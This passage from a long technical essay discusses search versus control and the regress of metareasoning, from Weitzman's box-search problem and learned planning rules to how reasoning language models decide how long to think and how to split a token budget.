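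The limits also depend on what the program may measure. *How many continuous measurements are needed to learn a vector?* (2024) shows that an adaptive program can be exponentially better than a non-adaptive one when the measurements can be any continuous functions of the input, not only linear ones. In some problems, no fixed schedule works because the number of measurements needed isn't known in advance. *Adaptive Approximation for Multivariate Linear Problems with Inputs Lying in a Cone* (2019) shows that if the inputs have a known maximum size, a program with a fixed schedule can be essentially optimal. Inputs that lie in a cone can be any size, and larger ones take more measurements. For the cones in the paper, only adaptive programs can guarantee a given accuracy, because they can use the data to determine how many more measurements they need.

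Like the node counts for Othello, all these results leave out the work of deciding what to examine next.

### A fixed order with an adaptive stop

In the cone problems, feedback determines how long to continue, among other things. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), an economics paper, describes a class of searches in which that is all feedback does. A searcher faces a row of closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown value, and knows the odds for each box. Opening a box costs a fee. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far, but can't take a box without opening it.

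Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value*. This is the number z for which

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c,

where X is the prize in the box and c is the fee. A searcher who already holds a prize worth exactly z would find opening the box neither worthwhile nor wasteful. The optimal rule is to open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and to stop as soon as the best prize found is at least as high as every remaining reservation value.

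Suppose that box R holds 10 or 0 with equal chances, box S certainly holds 6, and each costs 1 to open. R's reservation value z solves (10 − z)/2 = 1, so it is 8. S's solves 6 − z = 1, so it is 5. The searcher should therefore open R first, although its average prize is 5 and S's is 6. If R holds 10, the searcher stops with a net gain of 9. If R holds 0, the searcher opens S and gets 6 minus two fees, or 4, so the average net gain is 6.5.

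If the searcher opens S first, an even chance of replacing 6 with 10 is still worth the fee of 1. They therefore always open both boxes and net 8 or 4, an average of 6.0. No plan without feedback can do better. Opening R first averages 0.5 more, solely because it gives the searcher an even chance of saving the second fee.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work that followed Weitzman's, describes his example in which one box has a higher average prize, a lower fee and less variance than another, but the searcher should still open it second. A box with a small chance of a very large prize is worth opening early because it may make opening the others unnecessary.

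The searcher can work out the whole order before opening any box, because each box's reservation value depends only on its own odds and fee. The prizes are independent, so opening one box gives no information about the others. The search is optimal even though the searcher uses feedback only to decide when to stop, by comparing the best prize so far with the next reservation value on the list.

The rule fails if the searcher may take a box without opening it. *Pandoras box* gives the example of a student choosing between two schools. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal probability. A visit costs 0.25 and reveals the school's value, so A has a reservation value of 4 and B has one of 2.5. If the student has to visit a school before attending it, visiting A first is better, as the rule implies, because it nets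 2.5625 on average, compared with 2.5 for visiting B first.

If the student may attend a school without visiting it, starting with B becomes the better plan. It nets 2.625, while starting with A still nets 2.5625. When B turns out to be worth nothing, the student will go to A whatever a visit there would show, and so can save the cost of that visit.

In Weitzman's problem, opening a box only makes its prize available. If the searcher can also take unopened boxes, opening one can prevent a mistake too. The value of preventing that mistake depends on the other boxes, so a separate number for each box is no longer enough, as with Hay and colleagues' three candidates. Most search programs are in the student's position, since a chess program can always play a move it has hardly examined.

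### When the right step is already known

Trying candidates seems unnecessary when a program already has a rule for the right next step. In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, a reader called jimmy argues that having such a rule is the real difference between search and control. Demski had described pure control as what is left when a search lacks the resources to evaluate anything. According to jimmy, Demski has this backwards, and people search when they can't do control theory.

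The commenter's example is a hot tub at 60°F that should be at 102°F. No other pattern of switching the heater on and off will turn out to be surprisingly better than leaving it on while the water is too cold, so there is nothing to search for. A cook working without a recipe, by contrast, may have to finish the dish before discovering that they used too much of one ingredient at the start. The cook searches because it isn't clear at each step whether an action leads toward a good result.

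Ignorance of the situation can't be what makes search necessary. Demski's counterexample is chess, an extreme case of a problem where search is useful, even though the rules are fully known, nothing is random and neither player has hidden information. Someone who knows little about a situation can't design a good controller for it, but they can't set up a good search either, because a search needs a model in which to try things.

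In reply, jimmy says that the uncertainty in a simulated search is about how to do the mathematics, and compares this to integration, where a program can add up many thin slices under a curve, or someone who knows how can find the exact formula. The commenter also admits to using search at work. When an actuator kept overshooting its target, jimmy tried different settings until it stopped, which took two minutes, while the proper analysis would have been tedious and probably wrong.

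This version of the argument can accommodate chess, where we know the rules but have no formula for the best move. But it could become empty if "we don't know the control law" means only "we have to search". In principle, a table listing the best move in every position would be a control law for chess that needs no search. Nobody could store such a table, though, and filling it in would take far more search than playing any single game. To test jimmy's claim, we should ask whether a *quick* rule exists, and how many candidates a program can avoid trying if its rule is good but imperfect.

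The second of these has a neat answer for one family of algorithms, which Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, set out to improve. As in AlphaZero, a neural network gives each available action a probability. The search then expands the positions in its tree in order of

(d + 1) / π,

lowest first, where d is the number of steps taken to reach the position and π is the product of the network's probabilities for those steps. The search never expands more positions than the value of this formula at the solution. Suppose there are four actions at every step and the only solution takes ten steps.

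| Probability the network gives each correct action | Most positions the search can expand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 389 |
| 0.5 | 11,264 |

With a probability of 1, the program goes straight to the solution and tries nothing else, like the heater in the hot tub. At 0.5, the network is still much better than chance, and a blind search of the whole tree to that depth would expand about 1.4 million positions. But the program depends heavily on going back to try something else. Small errors at each step compound, so a long problem can require a lot of trial and error even with a policy that is usually right.

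### Rules that need no search, and rules that do

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest evidence that better rules cannot always remove the rest of the search. It deals with planning, where a program has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. For each type of puzzle, the researchers want one short set of rules that works for every puzzle of that type, however large.

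A program can follow two kinds of rule. Every option that an *ordinary* rule allows must work, since the program never returns to try another. In the Ferry puzzles, where a boat moves cars one at a time, such a rule can pick any car that still has to cross, because the order makes no difference. A *choose* rule needs only one of its options to work. The program tries one and, if it later gets stuck, returns and tries the next.

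In Peg Solitaire, for example, each jump removes a peg, and the aim is to end with only one. Drexler and colleagues use one choose rule to pick the peg that jumps and another to pick where it lands. A legal jump can leave pegs that no later jump can remove. To avoid every such jump without trying any, an ordinary rule would have to work out whether the rest of the puzzle is solvable, which is the original problem.

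A theorem about computational complexity makes this precise. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. Drexler and colleagues require their rules to pass a test that guarantees the program can't run forever. They prove that the number of steps on any line of play is then limited by a power of the number of objects in the puzzle. Each step takes little time, so a program that never backtracks always finishes quickly.

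Suppose a set of ordinary rules solved every solvable puzzle of some type. We could then run the rules to find out in polynomial time whether a given puzzle has a solution. If they reached the goal, there would be a solution, and if they stopped anywhere else, there would be none. So if deciding whether a puzzle of that type has a solution is NP-hard, no search-free policy of this kind can solve all the solvable ones unless P = NP.

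Choose rules raise the limit from P to NP, but the program may then take a very long time. If it faces k choices in a row with B options each, it may have to try B^k combinations. With two options per choice, ten choices give 1,024 combinations and thirty give over a billion. The program uses little memory, because it stores only its current line of play and its place in each list of options. Even with choose rules, these policies cannot solve some puzzles. The Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of d discs between pegs, takes at least 2^d − 1 moves, which is more than any of these policies can make.

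OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules for 43 sets of puzzles, with instructions to keep the number of real choices small. Other software checked each proposal on small training puzzles and sent the failures back to the model. Drexler and colleagues then tested the accepted rules on 1,890 new puzzles, most of them far larger. The rules solved 1,709, compared with 1,398 for Levitron, the best of three established planning programs. Results differed sharply between the puzzles for which the language model used choose rules and those for which it didn't.

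| Puzzles | Number | Learned rules | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without choose rules | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,117 |
| With choose rules | 390 | 223 | 281 |

The search-free rules solved 99% of their puzzles, mostly within a second. This supports jimmy's side of the exchange, because a program with the right rule doesn't have to search through these puzzles as general planning programs do. The comparison is a little unfair to Levitron, which has no rules written for this type of puzzle, but it is meant to show the effect of having such rules.

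Where the rules included choices, they solved 57%, fewer than Levitron, partly because the program tries the options of a choose rule in an arbitrary order. In Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck for good, the rules for the harder test set solved 3 of 30 puzzles, while Levitron solved 27. The program also keeps no record of which lines have failed. When Drexler and colleagues had it record the choice points it had already explored, it solved 17 more puzzles. So the program did badly where it had to try candidates with little to guide it.

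The theorem is about solving every solvable puzzle of a given type, so a search-free policy might still solve nearly all the puzzles that anyone cares about. It also excludes only policies that finish quickly, so it does not show that a slower program must use the extra time to try candidates one after another.

None of this affects the weak reading of the reduction claim. A program that backtracks when it gets stuck is responding to feedback, and we can describe it as a controller whose plant includes the options it has not yet tried. The problem is for the strong reading, on which steering fully explains selection. If P and NP differ, ordinary rules cannot be sufficient for NP-hard puzzles, however skillfully they are written. Drexler and colleagues extend what their rules can solve by adding a step that has two of Demski's marks of selection: the program can try any of the options, and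 a failed attempt only uses up time. Someone who counts that step as a control action must still include it in the list of actions.

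## What controls the controller

The rules that solve the Ferry puzzles without searching were themselves found by a search, in which a language model proposed rules and other software tested them. Similarly, if a metalevel policy chooses each computation in a search, someone has to find a good policy. This is usually a larger problem than the original one, and solving it may take another search, which needs its own policy.

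### Deciding how to decide

Economists ran into this regress when they tried to include the cost of thinking in their models. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory requires the person to work out the digit, because it follows from what they already know, even if the calculation costs more than the bet is worth.

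An obvious repair is to include the effort of calculating in the problem. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), calls the original problem P and the repaired one F(P). If P is how much to save for retirement, F(P) also asks how long to spend working that out. But F(P) takes effort to solve too, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on forever. Conlisk asks why someone who can't find the best answer to P should be able to find the best answer to F(P), which is often more complicated. In practice, he suggests stopping at F(P) anyway, because the later problems look too convoluted to describe anything people do.

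Settling for a good-enough answer doesn't obviously help, because someone still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options, as Thorstad (2022) points out in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*.

Lipman shows that the regress is at least not a contradiction. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can also try to find out whether the number is prime, perhaps with a calculator, but may not know whether the calculator can do it. A book of algorithms might answer that, so buying one is another option. Lipman proves that if we keep adding such options, continuing beyond every finite stage if necessary, the list eventually stops growing. It then includes every way of thinking about the options on it, and the agent takes whichever looks best. Only the economist building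 the model has to follow this sequence, not the agent, but the proof doesn't supply a procedure that a program could use.

### More states than the original problem

The metalevel MDP grows with the number of uncertain moves. In the earlier example, with one uncertain move and at most 22 simulations, it had 276 states, one for each possible count of wins and losses. With k uncertain moves and the same limit on total simulations, the number of states is the binomial coefficient C(22 + 2k, 2k).

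| Uncertain moves | States in the metalevel MDP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 276 |
| 2 | 14,950 |
| 3 | 376,740 |
| 5 | 64,512,240 |

The original problem has hardly changed, since in the last row the program still only has to pick one of six moves, including the safe one.

When the search algorithm is a planner for a moving agent, each state of the metalevel MDP combines a state of the world with a state of the planner's memory. Lin and colleagues prove that solving this MDP is at most polynomially harder than running the planner. However, their proof constructs the MDP by running the planner until it finishes and recording each state it passes through. By then the planner has already solved the original problem, so no metalevel decisions remain. The result also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner's memory will change. Even with that knowledge, metareasoning takes appreciable time,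 so the agent must also decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which restarts the regress.

### A cheap fixed rule

The simplest way to avoid a regress of controllers is to use a metalevel rule so fast that there is no need to decide whether to run it. The myopic policy is the standard choice. Lin and colleagues built a version of it for a planner that keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and gradually lowers that bound.

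Suppose the bound is 20 for going left and 21 for going right, and the last round of planning lowered these bounds by 2 and 6. The rule assumes that the next round will lower both by the same random fraction of their last drops, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. Going right will then look better if the fraction is above a quarter. On average, the bound for going left would fall to 19, while the lower of the two bounds would fall to 17.875. Another round is therefore worth 1.125, and the agent should plan if a round takes less than that. This assumes that the agent stays in the same place while it plans. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of actions.

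Lin and colleagues tested the rule on 100-by-100 windy grids. On the simplest grid, an agent using the rule beat agents that planned for a fixed number of rounds at the start or with a fixed probability at each step, even at their best settings. On another grid, thinking and acting were penalized about ten times as heavily in the starting square as elsewhere, and the agent using the rule left that square quickly and did its thinking later.

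The rule gained little on a grid where the wind usually carried the agent away from the goal while it planned. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and then setting off was nearly optimal there. The rule sometimes made the agent plan for longer, and the wind then carried it to squares it had never visited. The agent had no record of earlier drops in the bounds for those squares, so it had to plan again and drifted further.

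Lin and colleagues found that looking several rounds ahead gave poor results because their prediction errors accumulated. A rule that takes little computation avoids a regress of controllers by ignoring some relevant factors. Accounting for more of them requires someone to build a better model of the planner.

### A budget for metareasoning

A program can instead treat metareasoning as one more use of its time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time into

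t = t_e + t_m + t_mm,

where t_e is the time spent solving the problem, t_m the time spent on finding a better way to solve it, and t_mm the time spent on deciding how to divide the rest.

In their simplest case, the program only has to decide when to stop. After t_e seconds its answer is worth 1 − e^(−k·t_e), and each second costs c. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best running time:

t_e* = ln(k/c) / k.

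With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the penalty for delay, c, doubles to 0.08, the program should stop after 2.23 seconds, for a net value of only 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for t_mm, since the program only has to evaluate a formula.

Metareasoning may also increase k, the speed at which the answer improves. Suppose each second of metareasoning adds 0.05 to k, and the program needs an answer worth 0.9. Without metareasoning, the program takes 23 seconds. It does best with 4.8 seconds of metareasoning followed by 6.8 seconds of solving, which takes about half as long. If each second added less than about 0.004 to k, the program should start solving at once.

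The regress stops at t_mm because a formula gives the answer to the last problem. Russell notes in a later review that this requires an object-level problem restricted enough that the program can solve the metalevel problem in constant time. Someone also has to supply k, c and the effect of metareasoning on k.

In *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, Breese and Horvitz (1990) tried the approach on belief networks like the one in the ventilator example. Their program could either keep looking for a better way to group the variables or stop and calculate with the best grouping it had found. The benefit of controlling this choice depended on how they modelled the penalty for delay.

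### Optimizing the program

Russell came to think that the regress results from optimizing the wrong thing. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object to the demand that a program run the best possible computations for every decision. No program may be able to meet it, because finding those computations takes time. They propose that the designer look for the best program that a given machine can run:

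l_opt = argmax_l V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, l ranges over the programs it can run, E is the set of environments it may face, and V is the program's average performance there. They call such a program *bounded optimal*. One always exists if the machine has finite memory, because it can hold only finitely many programs. Time spent on metareasoning needs no separate treatment, since any delay it causes already affects V.

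Their example is a machine that reads the address on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures. A takes 1 second and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the following 10 seconds, and when it does, the machine uses the best result it has.

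| Program | Average quality |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.18 |
| B only | 0.25 |
| C only | 0.21 |
| A, then C | 0.28 |
| A, then B | 0.30 |

The best program runs A and then B, and never uses the most accurate procedure. If the designer knew exactly when the next letter would arrive, the best program would run only the most accurate procedure that finished in time. In either case, the designer does the calculation once, and the machine sorts every letter without metareasoning.

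Russell and Subramanian compare their method to optimal control, in which an engineer designs a controller for a plant. Control theory usually treats the controller's response as instantaneous, but Russell and Subramanian count the time its program takes to run. This explains why the regress doesn't trouble engineers much. Boyd's heater calculates its next power level so quickly that nobody has to control the calculation.

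The drawback is that the designer now has the hard problem. Das points out that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and that even when this is clear, finding the best program is usually intractable.

### Learning the policy

Training can take over some of the designer's work. In the Hex program described earlier, Hay let a policy choose between trying a simulated move and playing a real one. *Metalevel RL for MCTS*, Langlois's slides on the thesis, lists the inputs available to the policy, including the number of visits to each part of the tree, the average results there, and the current depth.

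The policy moved through the tree one step at a time, so it never had to examine the whole tree to choose a computation. Hay designed the family of possible policies to include UCT and AlphaGo's rule as special cases, so training could start from UCT and improve on it. Part of the learned policy's quality therefore came from UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had worked out by hand.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) left much less for training to discover. Their method, which they describe in *Learning to select computations*, is called *Bayesian metalevel policy search* (BMPS). It relies on the fact that the benefit of computing optimally is normally at least the benefit of one computation and at most the benefit of perfect information. BMPS estimates the value of a computation as

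w₁·(benefit of one computation) + w₂·(benefit of perfect information) + w₃·(benefit of perfect information about the relevant candidates) − w₄·(cost),

where the first three weights add up to 1. Training only has to find good weights.

The earlier example with two moves shows why this helps. After one win, one more simulation has no benefit, so the myopic policy stops. Learning the exact winning frequency would add about 0.042, while each simulation subtracts 0.01. With w₄ = 1, any weight above 0.24 on perfect information makes the program continue, as the optimal policy does.

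Callaway and colleagues tested BMPS on choices among two to five uncertain moves, with at most 24 simulations and a range of costs. The table shows the average payoff minus the cost of the simulations.

| Method | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 |
| BMPS | 0.654 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 |
| As many simulations as possible | 0.20 |

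The deep learning method did worse than BMPS although it trained on more than five times as many examples. In a simpler problem, where the program only had to decide when to stop, the best mixture of weights changed with the penalty for each computation. The myopic value predicted the true value perfectly when the penalty was large, but perfect information mattered more when the penalty was small.

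BMPS was also tested on planning a path through a branching tree, where the program could pay to uncover the reward at any point. It achieved 98.4% of the optimal payoff on trees two and three levels deep. The optimal policy wasn't computed for deeper trees because that would have taken more than six hours. A tree with six levels has only 64 paths but 127 rewards, each of which may be good, bad or still unknown, so the program can be in about 10^60 states of knowledge. BMPS still did better than the myopic policy on the deeper trees, and its lead grew with depth.

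None of these scores includes the time that metareasoning takes, so Callaway and colleagues added a test that does. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. A supercomputer can simulate the damage to one city at a time, and BMPS chooses which city to simulate next. Each choice took 1 to 3 milliseconds, but the researchers counted it as 3.6 seconds to be cautious. With 15-minute simulations, this leaves time for 95 simulations instead of 96. BMPS still led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, so its choices more than made up for the lost simulation.

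The test does not count training, which took place beforehand. Training is worthwhile if the same kind of problem comes up often enough. Conlisk adds the stricter condition that people who adapt by experience will not settle on the best amount of deliberation unless that amount stays the same from one problem to the next, which is unlikely in a changing environment.

Later work relies even more on training. BMPS learns only a few weights, but in *Think Fast!* (2026), the successor to *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd and colleagues trained a neural network to control their planner. Researchers have also trained language models to weigh the value of further reasoning against its length.

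### How people plan

People face the regress too, but they don't get stuck in it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews research that models human thought as a metalevel MDP. A 2022 study by Callaway and colleagues applied this approach to planning. In such a model, imagining one step of a plan can be worthwhile even if it changes no decision by itself, because it can make further steps worth imagining.

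The participants chose a route through a diagram and used a mouse to uncover the rewards along the way, so the researchers could see what each person considered and in what order. They compared these records with the optimal metalevel policy and with simple rules such as always extending the most promising route. People's planning broadly followed the optimal policy and changed with the task as that policy did, while no single simple rule fitted all the tasks. People also departed from the optimal policy in systematic ways, which may reflect mental limits that the model leaves out.

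A good fit doesn't mean that people calculate the optimal policy, which the researchers needed a computer to find. Thorstad describes an increasingly popular view that people use a less demanding method, regulating their thinking mostly by responding to feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, instead of by reasoning about their own reasoning. The feeling of knowing a forgotten name has this function in a 2024 model of memory that Oh and Gobet describe. People keep searching if the feeling is strong and stop before wasting much time if it is weak. If this is right, the regress in people ends in a signal and a learned response to it, much as in BMPS.

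### Circular or layered

In all these systems, the regress of searches controlling searches ends in a rule that runs without deliberation about whether to run it. This favours the reduction claim, because that rule is a controller that turns the current state into the next computation, as Boyd's controller turns a temperature into a power level.

But most of these controllers came from selection. To train BMPS, Callaway and colleagues tried different sets of weights on 1,000 simulated problems each, tested the best five sets on 5,000 more, and kept the best one. This process has all four of Demski's marks of selection, since a bad set of weights did no harm and only the final set mattered. Russell and Subramanian's definition requires the best of all the programs that a machine can run, and in the mail example we found that program by comparing the ones on a list. Hay's training is a less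 clear case because it gradually adjusted one policy, but Demski also counts this kind of local search as selection.

A good controller can be found without comparing candidates. Horvitz and Breese used calculus to find their stopping time, but formulas like theirs exist only for simple problems.

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that training is also a controlled process. BMPS follows a rule that chooses the next weights to try based on the results of earlier trials. An opponent will then ask where this rule came from.

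The reduction isn't circular, because the controller can work without running the search it controls. Training compares policies and ends before the search begins comparing moves. The policy would still work if someone deleted the training program. Each layer depends on an earlier one, and the series ends at a rule that a person wrote by hand or, in human planning, at whatever evolution and experience have left in place. Thorstad similarly argues that we should separately judge the rationality of an action, of the deliberation behind it and of the choice of how to deliberate, without having to solve all these problems at once.

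The reduction is therefore layered, and each layer can be described as control, which is enough for the weak reading. It supports the strong reading less. A control description of the search predicts which computation the policy will choose, but explaining why the policy is good usually requires describing the process that produced it. That process kept several policies, or at least could have tried them, and returned one.

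## Language models that direct their own reasoning

In most of the systems described so far, one program proposes candidates and another, usually much simpler, chooses the next computation. A language model can do both. It writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers train *reasoning models* to write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In this chain, the same network proposes possible answers, checks or abandons them, and ends the reasoning.

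Researchers can also test these jobs separately to see which improves. They can sample many independent answers and pick one, let a single chain of thought run until it stops, or have a controller direct several workers.

### Many answers and a final choice

In repeated sampling, a model answers the same question N times without seeing its earlier attempts, and then a vote, a checking program or another model picks one answer. Because the sampling is open-loop, the method selects among finished answers but has almost no control over the computation that produces them.

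If each of N independent attempts is right with probability q, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.1 and 16 attempts, that is 81%, but an answer picked at random from the 16 is still right only 10% of the time. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that sampling more answers increases the share of problems with at least one correct answer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that the system benefits only if it can identify that answer. A judge that makes errors is subject to the optimizer's curse.

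The same computation could instead go into fewer, longer attempts. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, divide an attempt into finding a workable strategy and carrying it out. They measure computation in blocks of 200,000 tokens. If p(k) is the probability of first finding a strategy in block k, and ε(j) the probability of completing it within j blocks (counting the block in which the model found it), an attempt of K blocks succeeds with probability

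s(K) = Σ_k p(k) · ε(K − k + 1), summed from k = 1 to K.

Suppose an attempt without a strategy has a 20% chance of finding one in each block, and eight blocks are available in total. The table gives the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

| How the model carries out a strategy | Eight attempts of 1 block | Four of 2 | Two of 4 | One of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finishes in the same block | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
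| Always needs one more block | 0% | 59% | 74% | 79% |
| Finishes at once half the time, otherwise never | 57% | 55% | 50% | 42% |

Hasan and colleagues prove that the division makes no difference in the first case. In the second, short attempts run out of time. In the third, a long attempt can get stuck on a strategy it will never complete, and only a fresh start helps. Any correct answer counts as a success, so the table assumes that the final choice is always a correct answer when there is one.

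To measure execution separately, they gave models a solution sketch of at most 25 words for each of 57 olympiad problems. With the sketch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 162 of 171 attempts within one block and 168 within eight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so it gained much more from long attempts.

They also used these measurements to decide, for each problem, whether to continue an unfinished attempt or start again. On average, this rule found 1.50 fewer solutions per decision point than the better choice for each problem would have. Always continuing or always restarting, whichever worked better for the model, found 1.79 fewer. The improvement is small, and for one of the four models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, always restarting worked better than the rule.

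A model can also make its attempts one after another, using the earlier ones as feedback. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that independent attempts did better in mathematics and coding, although a model with more information should be able to do at least as well. Neither the final vote nor the longer input seemed to be the main cause. The larger factor was that models explored less once they had seen their earlier answers, so the candidates were more alike and offered less to choose between.

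### Searching within one chain

In the tree of thoughts method, a program outside the model stores several partial lines of reasoning in a tree. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes the method's separate mechanisms for proposing the next step and for estimating how promising each line is. A single chain of thought has no outside program to keep track of alternatives, so to backtrack, the model has to write that it will try something else. The abandoned work stays in the text, where it can influence everything that follows.

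Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that a model could learn to search in this way. They pointed out that published solutions leave out the dead ends, so a model trained only on those solutions has no examples of failed attempts to learn from. For example, one problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad has a solution of a few sentences that needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the more than 600 participants found it. Most tried standard approaches that led nowhere. They proposed training models on written records of whole searches, including the failed branches, and then improving the models by reinforcement learning. They also argued that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, already behaved as if it were searching within its text.

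A model that reasons in a single chain must also stop at a sensible point. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two older 32-billion-parameter models reasoned. They added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early, and cut it off at the token limit. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

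They attribute the decline to *overthinking*, in which a model abandons a correct answer. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right. These counts don't fit the accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onward, they count 61 changes to a wrong answer and 43 to a right one. That would be a net loss of 18 problems out of 60, but accuracy rises by 1.1 points over the same range. The drop after 12,000 tokens is also only about half a problem.

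The evidence that the curve flattens is stronger than the evidence of harm. The best length also varied with difficulty, from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in a second set to 7,500 for the hardest. Any single limit would therefore waste tokens on some problems and cut the reasoning short on others.

### A signal for when to stop

A model's own probabilities may contain a better signal of when to stop reasoning than its ordinary behaviour suggests. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. More than half of the correct responses in the study contained unnecessary steps like these.

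Their program develops several chains of reasoning at once, keeps the ones with the highest average log-probability per token, and returns the first to produce the end-of-reasoning marker. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with a version that ranks chains only by the probability of their latest token. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics problems. The two versions that keep several chains used four.

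| Method | Accuracy | Mean length of response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 tokens |
| Four chains, ranked by latest token | 79% | 2,129 tokens |
| Four chains, ranked by whole chain | 92% | 2,609 tokens |

The program stopped too early when ranking was by the latest token. Ranking by the whole chain gave shorter, more accurate answers. When the end marker appeared in such a chain, it tended to rank first among the possible continuations. Ordinary sampling misses many of these chains because it considers only the next token.

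The lengths in the table cover only the response that the program returns, so they leave out the work on the other chains. The program also found the better stopping point by comparing candidates, so this isn't evidence that a single chain controls itself well. But Huang and colleagues then trained models on chains found by a similar method, and the trained models gave shorter and more accurate answers without the extra chains. As with BMPS, selection during training produced a controller that could then work on its own.

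Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose in advance how much to reason. The first token of its response had to be one of three labels, which stood for almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning. In training, a correct answer under either of the first two labels earned a bonus that shrank with length. For correct answers, the first label gave the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, the second up to about 3,000, and the third beyond that. Under the first two labels, an answer longer than a fixed limit counted as wrong, so the model couldn't get the bonus by choosing a shorter label and then reasoning at length.

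On 500 new problems, the mean response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. Models trained to use one level of effort throughout would have needed about 27% more tokens to match that accuracy. The model mostly used the least reasoning on the easiest problems, although it had never seen their difficulty ratings. It used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on primary-school arithmetic, but only 12% fewer on AIME problems, nearly all of which require long reasoning.

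This is close to what Hansen and Zilberstein call fixed allocation, because the model chooses a level of effort from the question alone, before it has any evidence of how the reasoning is going. An earlier version of the system failed on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions were short at both levels of difficulty, and more reasoning did not fix the failures. The model therefore had no way to learn when more effort would help, and training soon settled on the same effort label for every problem.

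The main gain in these experiments is efficiency. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff between time and accuracy in a system that can skip reasoning altogether. When the system started reasoning on 577 questions instead of all 768, it took 18.7% less time and gave 652 correct answers instead of 657.

### Rationing effort across questions

Controlling effort is harder when several questions share one token budget, because tokens used on one question are unavailable for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven DeepSeek and Qwen models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model could see every question and its point value, and could work in any order or skip questions, but had one token limit for the whole exam. A good strategy would favour questions that offer more points per token.

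Most of the models largely worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The first two columns of figures below are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that later questions always get less effort. The last column compares the average score with that of a simple alternative, in which the model answers each question separately with an equal share of the tokens.

| Questions in the exam | Effort and position | Effort and point value | Score against an equal split |
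|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | +2.6 points |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.04 | −0.4 points |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | −5.0 points |

With 20 questions, all seven models did worse than they would have with an equal split, an open-loop schedule that ignores difficulty and points. Some of the difference may come from distraction by the other questions rather than poor allocation, since a model sees only one question at a time under the equal split.

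The models also chose badly which questions to work on. In one set of ten-question exams, their choices overlapped with the best-value questions no more than a random selection would. They used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve even when given each one alone with a much larger budget. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the same questions came in the opposite order.

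Telling the models to plan their time helped them spread it over more questions. In the 20-question exams, five of the models worked on 54% of the questions on average, up from 40%. But the effort they put into a question was no more closely related to its point value than before. The exams show that these models' ability to solve hard problems does not automatically make them good at deciding which problem to work on.

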